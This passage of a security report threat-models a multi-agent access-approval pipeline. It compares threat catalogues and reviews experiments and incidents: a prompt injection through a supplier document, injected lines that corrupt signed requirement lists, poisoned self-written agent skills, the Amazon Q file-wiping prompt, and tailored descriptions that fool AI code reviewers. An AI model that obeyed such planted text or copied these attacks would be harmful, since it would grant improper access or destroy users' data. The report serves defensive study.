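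OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the OWASP threat list to systems with several agents. *Overview*, the introduction to a community playbook based on this guide, explains that MAESTRO complements the list. The analyst takes threats from the list and looks for them in MAESTRO's layers.

OWASP chose not to follow MAESTRO in its main threat list because a formal method can put off newcomers and because MAESTRO also covers ordinary machine-learning and application threats. The multi-agent guide dates from April 2025, before version 1.1 of that list. The playbook numbers its own additional threats from T16 up, so T16 can refer to two different threats. A team should record the source and version next to each number.

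### Threats by risk and by technique

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, is a shorter list of broad risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. They include identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The list is separate from OWASP's Top 10 for applications that use language models. Its headings are useful for explaining priorities to managers but too broad for testing a design. For example, "identity and privilege abuse" could describe a stolen key, a misled agent or a dishonest administrator.

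MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sorts attacks by what the attacker does. In its ATT&CK catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as searching a computer for files that contain private keys. ATT&CK draws on observed attacks and describes how defenders can detect them. ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, catalogues attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection.

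The two MITRE catalogues are most useful once the team knows which attack it is worried about. An attack tree might contain a leaf called "steal the human approver's key", and the team can use ATT&CK to find several concrete methods and the traces each one leaves. Matching leaves to catalogue entries needs care, as ThreatForest's poor automatic matches showed. MITRE revises both catalogues regularly, so each match should include the catalogue version.

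### One forged approval in every catalogue

Suppose a bundle reaches the executor with an approval that the human approver never gave. The attacker might have signed it with their own key, stolen the approver's key, or added a new key to the trusted list under the approver's role. The executor would reject the first approval, because the key isn't on the trusted list, but accept the other two. An analyst who looked up these attacks would find roughly these entries.

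| Catalogue | Attacker's own key, not on the list | Approver's stolen key | New key added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA | An attestation from an unexpected issuer | Key theft at stage E, but only for the build platform's key | Outside stages A to I |
| OWASP's T1 to T17 | T9, identity spoofing; T12, communication poisoning | T9, identity spoofing | T3, privilege compromise |
| MAESTRO | Agent impersonation | Agent identity attack | Compromised agent registry |
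| OWASP Top 10 | Insecure communication between agents | Identity and privilege abuse | Identity and privilege abuse |
| ATT&CK | Code signing with the attacker's own certificate | Theft of private keys | Installing a root certificate |
| ATLAS | Relevant only if the attack involves an AI component | The same | The same |

SLSA has the most precise rule for the executor. A verifier should have a fixed list of recognised keys and the trust level of each, and every type of attestation should come from its expected issuer. Approval must also cover the final revision and apply to one specific context, so nobody can reuse one repository's approval in another. These requirements closely match the first condition of the executor's acceptance rule.

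The human approver's key gets less attention. SLSA requires authenticated identities, but it lists stronger protection against phishing and stolen access tokens only as a consideration for later versions. An attacker who takes over the approver's account could therefore meet the formal identity requirements. Adding a key to the executor's own list is hard to place in stages A to I because they follow an artifact towards its verifier, and this attack changes the verifier.

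OWASP's threat list and MAESTRO have an entry for each of the three attacks, but both are less precise about the remedies. For example, OWASP recommends cryptographic authentication of messages without specifying what the signature should cover. A company could follow that advice and still sign only the agent's name and the word "approved", which an attacker could attach to any file. MAESTRO's closest entries describe the identities of agents, but the forged approval here is a person's, so an analyst has to work out how to apply those entries to people.

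ATT&CK is stronger on how an attacker would obtain the approver's key. It offers little on what counts as an approval, since that depends on the company's own rules. ATLAS is relevant only if the attack involves an AI component, for example if the attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent reveal a credential. Copying the key from the human approver's laptop need not involve one.

An analyst using these entries could easily miss an approval that is granted because nobody answered. Nguyen and colleagues include this threat in their catalogue of threats to multi-agent systems. Some systems carry out a request automatically when the time for approval runs out, so an attacker can submit one on a Friday with a two-hour limit and have it take effect before anyone returns on Monday. In the access pipeline, a missing signature stops the file. But if somebody configured the approval program to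 sign when time ran out, the executor would receive a valid signature from the correct key.

### A comparison of 16 frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues built this catalogue to measure how well existing frameworks cover the threats to multi-agent systems, and submitted the work in response to a NIST request for information. Such a request collects public comments and sets no rules for how agents should prove their identity, sign artifacts or obtain approval. The researchers cite two NIST documents as reference points, the AI Risk Management Framework and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Both address AI systems in general.

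Nguyen and colleagues first wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. They then prompted a generative model to look for threats in each component and connection, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the results, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope. The final catalogue has 193 main items in nine categories, including injection, memory poisoning, identity and provenance, and workflow architecture. The team scored 16 frameworks against every item on a three-point scale, making 3,088 judgements.

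OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which produced the T1 to T17 list, came first with 65.3% coverage. It also ranked first for the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office ranked first for development and operation. The weakest categories were non-determinism, with an average score of 1.231 across all frameworks, and data leakage, with 1.340. The researchers expected an average of at least 2. Five items were not covered by any framework.

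Non-determinism means that an agent can respond differently to the same input. In the access pipeline, the reviewer agent might reject a file and later approve an identical one, so an employee who files the same ticket repeatedly gets several chances at approval. A threat model that records only whether the reviewer agent passed a test would omit this risk.

Nguyen and colleagues report a figure of 65.3% for OWASP, but they also report that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. These results conflict if 65.3% is the share of threats that OWASP covers. The figure may instead be an average score expressed as a percentage of the maximum. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the expected minimum, and a framework that addressed nothing would still receive 33.3%. This is only an inference from the published averages, but it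 is a reason to use the figure to rank frameworks and not to measure protection.

The researchers built the catalogue using prompts that required the model to explain why each threat differed from those that NIST and others had already documented for single AI systems, so frameworks that concentrate on established threats were likely to score poorly. The low averages are therefore less surprising, and a low score doesn't show that a framework is weak on ordinary attacks such as key theft.

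Some items also overlap. One covers tools that are hard to see in several kinds of interface, including inline suggestions and chat windows, and another covers the same problem in inline suggestions. A framework that ignores the problem could lose points twice. The researchers assigned the scores themselves and had to judge whether a general recommendation covers a specific threat. Another team could reasonably produce a different total, so a difference of a few points between two frameworks should carry little weight.

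### Choosing a combination

For each of the four attackers in the access pipeline, the following table rates how easily an analyst using each catalogue would find the attack and a suitable defence. The ratings are judgements about this system only.

| Attacker | SLSA | OWASP's T1 to T17 | MAESTRO | ATT&CK and ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a malicious proposal | Weak: covers the review process but not a reviewer who falls for a trick | Good: covers manipulated goals, misused tools and overloaded reviewers | Good: covers manipulated goals and evasion of security agents | Partial: ATLAS covers prompt injection |
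| Holder of a stolen or misused key | Partial: detailed for the build platform's key | Partial: names stolen identities but gives general advice | Partial: mostly about the identities of agents | Good: ATT&CK covers methods of theft and their traces |
| Party who alters artifacts between steps | Good: specifies what to verify at stages F and G | Partial: recommends authenticated messages | Partial: helps locate the weak component | Partial: describes the interception but not the acceptance rule |
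| Insider who operates the system | Partial: calls for controls on administrators | Weak: covers permissions and logs but has no entry for a dishonest operator | Partial: covers altered logs and infrastructure | Partial: covers misuse of valid accounts |

SLSA and OWASP's threat list are the most useful pair for the access pipeline because they overlap so little. SLSA covers the file's path from submission to the executor and provides conditions that a program can check. OWASP covers the ticket's text and the behaviour of the agents that read it, most of which happens before SLSA's supply chain begins. The team can then use ATT&CK for the stolen-key branch of its attack tree, where experience from ordinary break-ins applies directly.

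MAESTRO would add less here because the pipeline has only two agents and most of the relevant entries repeat threats from OWASP's list. A company that runs its own models and infrastructure might choose MAESTRO, since it could assign each layer to the team that maintains it.

These catalogues cover the operator least of the four attackers, and combining them does not fully fix this. The team has to return to its own diagram and list everything the operator can change, starting with the policy and the trusted keys. SLSA's questions for assessing a build platform are a good basis for the interview. They cover how an employee could use privileged access to influence a build, which controls would detect or prevent it, and roughly how many employees have such access.

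## Malicious proposals that honest agents sign

An attacker with no signing key or staff account needs somebody else to bring their text into the pipeline. They might send an employee a document that ends up attached to a ticket, or edit a web page that the proposer agent looks up. If the pipeline accepts outside proposals, as many open-source projects do, they could also submit a finished file.

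The access pipeline's policy check rejects public access, so no approved change can give someone outside the company access to the sales reports. The outsider could still try to open the folder to a very large internal group, then read the reports through any staff account they later take over.

| Field | Outsider who supplies content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Read access to the sales reports for the all-staff group |
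| Starting access | None inside the company; can send documents to employees or change a page that an agent reads |
| Capabilities | Chooses the wording of that content, including text that people can't see; can try several versions |
| Limits | Holds no key or account; can't edit the file, the approvals or the policy; usually can't see whether an attempt worked |
| Evidence left | The document or page, if the platform kept a copy of what the agent read |
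| What would stop it | Code that compares the group in the file with the group the employee selected; a policy that lists which groups may read which folder |

The evidence is weaker than it would be against an employee who wrote a malicious ticket. The records name an innocent person as the requester, and the web page may have changed by the time anyone looks. The platform should therefore keep a copy of everything the agents read.

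### From a document to a signed file

Suppose an employee requests access for the finance group and attaches a supplier's document. One line in the document claims that the company has merged the finance group into the all-staff group. The bad change can then go through without any forgery:

1. The proposer agent reads the ticket and the document and writes the all-staff group into the configuration file.
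2. The platform records, correctly, which agent wrote the file and which ticket it used.
3. The reviewer agent reads the same ticket and document, finds an explanation for the change of group and signs the file's digest.
4. The human approver accepts the same explanation and signs too.
5. The executor finds two valid approvals of the right digest and a valid release signature. The policy check allows read access for an internal group.

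The human approver might have caught the error by asking the folder's owner, but no signature check could have.

The comparison that might reveal the false claim depends on where the claim enters. If only the proposer agent sees it, for example in a tool result, a reviewer who reads the original ticket will notice that the employee asked for a different group. If the claim is in the ticket or its attachment, the file and the request seem to agree.

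A person who opens the attachment may not see everything the agent sees. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges prompt injection problems in two of Amazon's coding tools. The tools could run certain commands involving a malicious file without asking the user, and invisible control characters could sometimes obscure those commands. The problems arose only when the tool deliberately accessed the file in an open chat session.

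### An experiment with signed requirement lists

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues measured how often bad content leads to a bad action. An orchestrator agent is the only one that sees the user's request, and it writes a handoff, a message that tells the other agents what the user requires. Two worker agents each propose values for some of the settings, and a merger agent combines their proposals into a decision. The system then commits (carries out) the decision unless a check stops it.

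In one of the fictional requests, an administrator grant requires a security review, and a security review requires the supplier's VPN to be off. The team wants both the grant and the VPN, but the two rules together forbid having both. An agent that loses the second rule will therefore tend to switch the VPN on. Chen and colleagues built every task this way, so that if one requirement was lost or changed, the preferred decision would be a violation.

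They compared several kinds of handoff. The simplest was free text, and the second was structured JSON, a data format with named fields. Neither had any check on the final decision. In a variant of the JSON handoff, a language model checked the decision. The remaining handoffs used a requirement list, which worked as follows:

1. The orchestrator copies each mandatory requirement word for word and adds a formula that code can evaluate.
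2. Code discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request or whose formula is invalid.
3. Code adds an identifier for the task and signs the list.
4. Code at the receiving end verifies the signature, and later evaluates every formula against the merger's decision.
5. If the decision violates an item, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If that fails, the system abstains.

An unsigned list otherwise went through the same steps. The experiment also included an "oracle" list, built from the correct requirements so that the orchestrator couldn't make a mistake.

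Each handoff ran under five conditions. One had no attacker, and in another a model shortened the handoff to at most 120 words. The other three were attacks: a relay altered one requirement in transit, a worker received a tool result stating that the requester had revised the requirement, or the merger received a tool result stating that the requirement was only advisory. The 48 tasks, six handoffs and five conditions gave 1,440 runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The table gives the share of runs that ended in an unsafe commit, meaning a committed decision that violates at least one original requirement.

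| Condition | Free text | JSON | JSON with model checker | Unsigned list | Signed list | Oracle list, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Shortened handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Altered in transit | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| False tool result to a worker | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
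| False tool result to the merger | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

Across the three attacks, signed lists reduced the rate of unsafe commits to 9.0%, from 69.4% for JSON without any check. This difference of 60.4 percentage points combines the effects of checking the decision and signing the list. The improvement was much smaller over handoffs that already had some check. Across the same attacks, the rate was 29.2% for JSON with a model checker and 35.4% for the unsigned list.

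The signature made a difference only when the relay altered the list. Violations then occurred in 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists, because the code checked the decision against the forged formula, and in none with signed lists. The researchers treat this result as a sanity check because, by design, any change to the list breaks the signature.

Signed lists also didn't help Qwen3-8B make better decisions. Without an attacker, the system committed a correct decision in 43.8% of runs with either JSON or signed lists. With signed lists, it abstained in 39.6% of runs, where the JSON version would often have committed a violation. When the relay altered the list, the system abstained in 97.9% of runs and completed no requests, so an attacker in that position can stop all work but can't get a bad decision through.

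Part of the experiment was repeated with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-4-12b, on 36 tasks each. Without an attacker, unsafe commit rates were 2.8% and 8.3% with plain JSON, and 11.1% and 16.7% with signed lists. Signed lists were also worse when a worker received a false tool result. The orchestrator had sometimes extracted a requirement wrongly, and the code then enforced the mistake. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator produced no usable list for eight of the 36 tasks. For these two models, signed lists improved safety only against alteration in transit, where unsafe commits fell from 83.3% and 100% to zero.

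### Corruption before signing

The three attacks described so far happen after the orchestrator has written its list. Chen and colleagues later attacked the step before that by appending one adversarial line to the text that the orchestrator reads. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. This attack is the closest match to the supplier's document in the access pipeline.

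| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, attack | JSON, no attack | JSON, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 2.8% | 72.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 8.3% | 97.2% |

In every unsafe commit with a signed list, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. There were 18 such commits with Qwen3-8B, 23 with gpt-oss-20b and 35 with gemma-4-12b. The targeted requirement was missing or wrong in 62.5% of Qwen3-8B's lists, but its rate of unsafe commits was lower because the system often abstained when the decision violated some other item.

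The signature was valid in all these cases because it covers the list as the orchestrator wrote it. The code compares the merger's decision with the signed list and finds no violation, because the list omits the requirement. Comparing the list with the original request would reveal the omission, but the receiving agents never see the request. Even if a later agent noticed the omission and restored the requirement, the receiving code would reject the list because it would no longer match its signature.

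Signing therefore made little difference to this attack. Qwen3-8B committed violations in 41.7% of runs with unsigned lists and 37.5% with signed ones. The gap was larger for gpt-oss-20b (80.6% unsigned, 63.9% signed), but the signed and unsigned lists had the same content. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gap to chance differences in how the later agents responded to a prompt that included the signature.

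These rates come from small, artificial tasks. Each request had three settings and two mandatory requirements that a formula could express exactly, while a real requirement might be "only people who need the reports". None of the tested models was a flagship. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, attempted only 12 tasks, and its unsafe commits with signed lists rose from one to nine. A stronger model might ignore the added line more often. However, the researchers used three fixed templates, always at the end of the request, and did not try to optimise or hide them. An attacker who tailored the text to the model would probably succeed more often.

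### Quotation, code checks and a gate before signing

Requiring a verbatim quotation stops the orchestrator from inventing requirements. In the runs without an attacker, the code discarded only three of 149 items for inexact quotations and another seven for invalid formulas. Most of the remaining mistakes had exact quotations. Of the 139 items the code kept, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had listed as mandatory.

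Quotation is also a weak defence against text planted in the request, because the orchestrator can quote an injected sentence accurately. Nor can checking the quotations in a list reveal a requirement that the list omits.

Checking decisions with code worked better than asking another model to check them. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on 61 decisions by Qwen3-8B that violated a requirement after a false tool result, giving the code and the model checker the same list and decision in each case. The code caught 78.7% of the violations and the model checker 59.0%. The code's false-alarm rate on 28 correct decisions was also 42.9 percentage points lower. The other two models produced only four and 11 violations for this comparison, too few to test the difference. A better checker model or prompt might have narrowed the gap.

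The code missed 21.3% of the violations because it could check only what the orchestrator had listed. With the oracle list, there were no unsafe commits under any of the five original conditions, and correct decisions without an attacker rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. Improving the list would therefore help more than improving the check.

The researchers then designed a gate that checks the list before the code signs it. The gate verifies the quotations, looks for words of obligation such as "must" or "never" in each quoted sentence, and checks that an exception covers every setting it mentions. It also searches the request for sentences with such words and blocks signing if the list omits any of them. They applied the gate to recorded runs, without calling the models again.

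| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commits under attack, without the gate | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |
| Unsafe commits under attack, with the gate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests refused without an attack | 45.8% (22 of 48) | 11.1% (4 of 36) | 22.2% (8 of 36) |
| Refused requests that would have ended in an unsafe commit | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Refused requests that would have failed anyway | 11 | 0 | 2 |
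| Refused requests that would have succeeded | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The refusals prevented less work than the refusal rates suggest. Of the 120 requests without an attack, the gate blocked only five that would otherwise have succeeded. Still, somebody has to deal with every refusal, and an access system that refused almost half of all requests would be hard to tolerate.

All 76 unsafe commits that the gate prevented failed the scan for omitted requirements. Labelling the added line as text from outside the request changed no result, although separating trusted from untrusted text is a common recommendation.

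The zeros in the table are a best case, because Chen and colleagues took some of the gate's word lists from the same templates they used for the attack. An attacker who phrased a requirement differently could escape the scan. The gate also doesn't detect when the orchestrator quotes a sentence correctly but puts a different permitted number in the formula. The test did not include two further proposals: having a person confirm high-impact items before signing, and storing the check results with the signature.

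The access pipeline can use a simpler version of the gate. If employees select the folder and the group from lists, the executor can compare those two fields with the file it is about to apply. The supplier's document could still mislead both agents, but the executor would find "finance" in the form and "all staff" in the file, and refuse to apply it. This works only if the executor receives the form directly from the ticket system, because an agent that copied the fields could copy them wrongly. It also doesn't protect against an employee who deliberately selects the wrong group.

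### Skills that agents write for themselves

Some agents store what they learn as skills, which are reusable instructions or programs. A malicious ticket normally affects one decision, but if an agent turns the ticket's content into a skill, it can affect every similar decision afterwards. For example, the reviewer agent might conclude from several such tickets that requests mentioning an audit need no confirmation from the folder's owner. The agent wrote this rule, so a signature on it would correctly identify an honest author.

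*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that write new skills after reading others in a shared library. It planted malicious skills in the library and measured how often an agent copied the harmful code into a skill of its own. Across six models and 153 programming tasks, agents did so in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. These planted skills encouraged copying, but one model copied harmful code in 11.1% of tasks without that encouragement.

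Deleting the planted skills didn't stop three of the six models from spreading the harmful code, because their own copies were still in the library. With Qwen3, one of the three, 68% of tasks in the fifth round produced another malicious skill. A filter that looks for the attacker's submission can't find these copies because the agent has renamed them and stored them as its own work.

Wu and colleagues reduced the rate to at most 6.7% by adding a fixed instruction to the agent's system prompt, with no significant loss in completed tasks. They call this a soft control that depends on the model, and they combine it with a signed quarantine for new skills.

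An attacker may not even need to publish a skill. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that turn records of past tasks into skills. They supplied three altered records in each batch of 30. One system, SkillClaw, wrote the attacker's behaviour into a skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%), and a differently built system, Trace2Skill, did so in 369 of 600 (61.5%). Three consistent records were much more effective than one, because repetition makes a behaviour look like a useful lesson.

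The tests used harmless stand-ins for the attacks and examined only the text of the finished skills, so they don't show how often an agent would have acted on them. The tests also ran with SkillClaw's optional quality checks switched off. Those checks assess quality, not who supplied a record, so it is hard to tell how many altered records they would have removed.

*SkillJack* (2026) reports the same weakness in two other systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, where harmful content survived the step that condenses experience into a skill. According to Wu and colleagues, that study used a single model. *SkillPoison* (2026), however, reports that existing attacks that succeed on a single task often fail to accumulate into a lasting skill, but it also describes an attack designed to overcome this.

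In each of these systems, untrusted text becomes trusted instruction when the agent writes the skill, much as it does when the orchestrator writes its requirement list. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that a skill should count as untrusted code, whoever signed it, until someone has verified its behaviour. The attackers he considers include an agent that writes and registers a harmful skill by mistake. Under his scheme, a human must approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill. An agent can't raise a skill's verification level, and a skill that changes during a session must be verified again before the next session.

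Metere works at the company that makes the scheme's reference software. He tested one of its checks, which compares the actions in the log with the changes that actually occurred. In 27,000 simulated runs, it found all the faults he had planted and raised no false alarms. But the check compares only the type and target of each action. Metere acknowledges that writing malicious content to an approved file passes, so the check would not catch the attacks in this section.

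A team that lets its reviewer agent learn should treat each new skill as a proposal. Someone other than the agent should approve it, and the platform should record which tickets the skill came from. If one of those tickets turns out to be malicious, the team can find and remove every skill that depended on it, including later copies.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider got a malicious change into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs as an extension of the editor Visual Studio Code. The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit to an open-source project. According to an AWS bulletin (2025), an automated build ran the proposed code, which extracted the access token for the project's repository from the build environment.

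AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the token had broader permissions than it should have, which let the attacker add malicious code directly to the repository. The release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed to users. A syntax error prevented the code from running, and AWS found that it had changed no services or customer systems. AWS then revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

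404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the planted content told the AI agent to delete the user's files and restore the computer to a nearly new state. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* describes code designed to call Amazon Q's command-line program. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that the person who claimed responsibility dated the pull request to 13 July and the release to 17 July. It also reports more than 964,000 installations, but this figure counts every installation since the extension first appeared, not just those of the malicious version.

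Version 1.84.0 very probably carried a valid signature. VS Code's *Extension runtime security* explains that Microsoft's marketplace signs every extension on publication and that the editor checks the signature during installation. AWS's bulletins don't mention the signature, so this is an inference from the normal process. If the signature was valid, the malicious code was already in the package when the marketplace signed it.

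This case differs from the supplier's document in that AWS describes no reviewer who read and approved the malicious code. The attacker started with a proposal, obtained a credential and used it to avoid review. The access pipeline's executor would have rejected a file added this way because neither the reviewer agent nor the human approver had signed its digest.

The first step could still happen there if the company automatically tested proposed configuration files in an environment that held the executor's cloud credentials. A malicious proposal might then expose those credentials before anyone had reviewed it. AWS advises customers not to automatically build pull requests from untrusted contributors and to remove write permissions that a build doesn't need. For the access pipeline, this means testing proposals in an environment with no signing keys and no credentials for the real cloud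 account.

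## Reviewers who are deceived, careless or colluding

The attacker in the Amazon Q case avoided review altogether. SLSA notes that a two-person review could have caught the SushiSwap contractor's change. An approval adds security because the attacker then needs a second party to make a mistake or join in. It adds nothing if that party would have approved anything, so its value depends on four conditions:

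- **The reviewer sees the full change.** The human approver needs the file and the ticket, not only a notification that a request is waiting.
- **The reviewer understands it.** A group name means little to an approver who doesn't know who belongs to the group.
- **The reviewer is independent of the author.** An approver who wants the sales reports for their own project has a reason to say yes.
- **The reviewer can refuse.** If a manager overrules every refusal, the approval is a formality.

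A valid signature doesn't show that any of these conditions held. The first condition can fail without an attacker. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a call to a second model counts as a review only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material, gave a usable answer and was independent. In a synthetic test, a cancelled review still counted as complete. In the access pipeline, the program that holds the reviewer agent's key should therefore sign only after the reviewer explicitly approves the whole file, and should treat a cut-off or empty answer as a refusal.

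### SLSA's review threats

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, in the working draft of the specification, lists ways to get a bad change through the official process without administrator privileges. The table's last column gives an equivalent in the access pipeline.

| Threat | SLSA's response | In the access pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| One actor controls several accounts | Nobody may control or influence more than one account with review rights | The human approver can also edit the reviewer agent's instructions |
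| A robot account submits changes without review | Two people review every change, including a robot's | The proposer agent's files skip review |
| A rule exempts some changes | Remove the exception | Renewals of existing access skip the human approver |
| The reviewer can't see what the change does | Display the change in a form that people can judge | The file identifies a group only by a number |
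| A later step in a series hides a harmful one | Every step goes through the full process | One batch grants access and then removes it, so the net change is zero |
| Two trusted people collude | Not currently addressed, but stricter policies can reduce the risk | The employee and the human approver agree on an improper request |
| A change looks harmless but contains a disguised flaw | Not currently addressed | The file names a small group that contains a much larger one |
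| The reviewer approves without reading | Not currently addressed | The human approver signs straight from the notification |

SLSA also lists changes made after review, which the digest in the executor's first condition would expose. Code can enforce most of the responses in the upper part of the table. The three threats that SLSA leaves open depend on what a reviewer thinks or intends, which code repository settings can't control.

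SLSA's advice on robots applies directly to agents. It requires two people, not counting the robot, to review a robot's change. Somebody who controls a robot account as well as their own can approve their own work, so a common solution, according to SLSA, is to bar robots from contributing or reviewing, or to require more human reviews when they do.

The access pipeline also falls one person short of this standard. The reviewer agent's approval is still worth requiring, because it gives the pipeline another chance to stop a bad file, but it shouldn't replace a human's approval. The company should also deny the human approver access to the agent's instructions, model and stored notes. Otherwise one person could produce both approvals with two different keys.

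### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad files. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If they tend to miss the same files, the share is higher:

```
P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)
```

Here p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, each reviewer's score has variance p(1 − p), and the two scores have covariance P(both miss) − p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. All these inputs are illustrative.

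| Correlation ρ | Bad files that both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses a file the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. But individual skill matters too. With miss rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss a problem 12% of the time. Halving the correlation to 0.25 would reduce joint misses to 8%, while halving both miss rates to 10% would reduce them to 5.5%.

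The formula describes an average over some set of bad files. An attacker who knows which kind of request both reviewers tend to miss will submit that kind, and the joint miss rate for those files could be far above 12%.

### Shared mistakes between language models

Using models from different suppliers may not keep the correlation low. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the correlation ρ.

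Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did measure that correlation. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, mostly deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the dataset. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)
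```

For k = 9 models and ρ = 0.391, this gives about 2.2 votes. On that dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight models on 1,133 pairs of answers, which makes the ten models equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

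If the two reviewers' misses in the example had a correlation between 0.206 and 0.391, both would miss about 7% to 10% of bad files instead of 4%. This is only a rough guide, because neither study tested approvals of code or access changes, and Kohli tested some fairly old models, such as GPT-4o.

### How well AI reviewers judge code

Studies of code review give very different impressions of how good the models are. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for an agent using Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. On a company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those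 bugs required knowledge of the project that wasn't in the change.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) asked ten models for a verdict instead of comments. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them correct and half wrong. On average, the models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The ten included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, so the result isn't due to outdated models.

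Much of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Yang and colleagues gave credit for finding a known bug but didn't penalize false alarms, so an agent that comments on everything suspicious can score well. The reviewer agent's approval is a verdict, so the 53% figure is more relevant to it. That figure may still be too pessimistic for the access pipeline. A coding agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so they were probably harder to spot than average, and a short configuration file is simpler than most code.

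### Misleading descriptions and comments

A reviewer normally reads the author's explanation along with the change. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such context by showing six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 repaired files. Each model saw every file with five different introductions, ranging from neutral to a firm statement that the code did or did not contain a specific flaw, for a total of 14,910 queries.

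When the introduction firmly stated that the flaw was absent, detection fell by 16 to 94 percentage points for five of the models and by seven for Claude Opus 4.5. With a neutral introduction, most of the models flagged over 95% of the vulnerable files, but they also flagged at least 88% of the repaired ones. Although some of those alarms concerned real but unrelated bugs, the high detection rates are less impressive than they look because the models flagged nearly everything.

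The researchers then tested two review tools in isolated copies of 20 real projects, using changes that brought back 33 old vulnerabilities. Simply claiming that an expert had checked the code had almost no effect and sometimes raised suspicion. An adversary who could test explanations on a private copy of the reviewer, and revise them after each rejection, got 32 of the 33 changes approved. The tools had accepted four of these even with a neutral description.

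*Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, cites a study by Thornton in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models, although that test had only 100 samples. Text can also mislead models when there is no attacker. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model accepted a faulty condition because both the comment and the description stated what the code should have done.

In the access pipeline, an explanation that the proposer agent attaches to the file could influence the reviewer agent in the same way.

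### Approval fatigue in people

Human approvers can let dangerous commands through, especially after many routine requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent that asked for permission before acting. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

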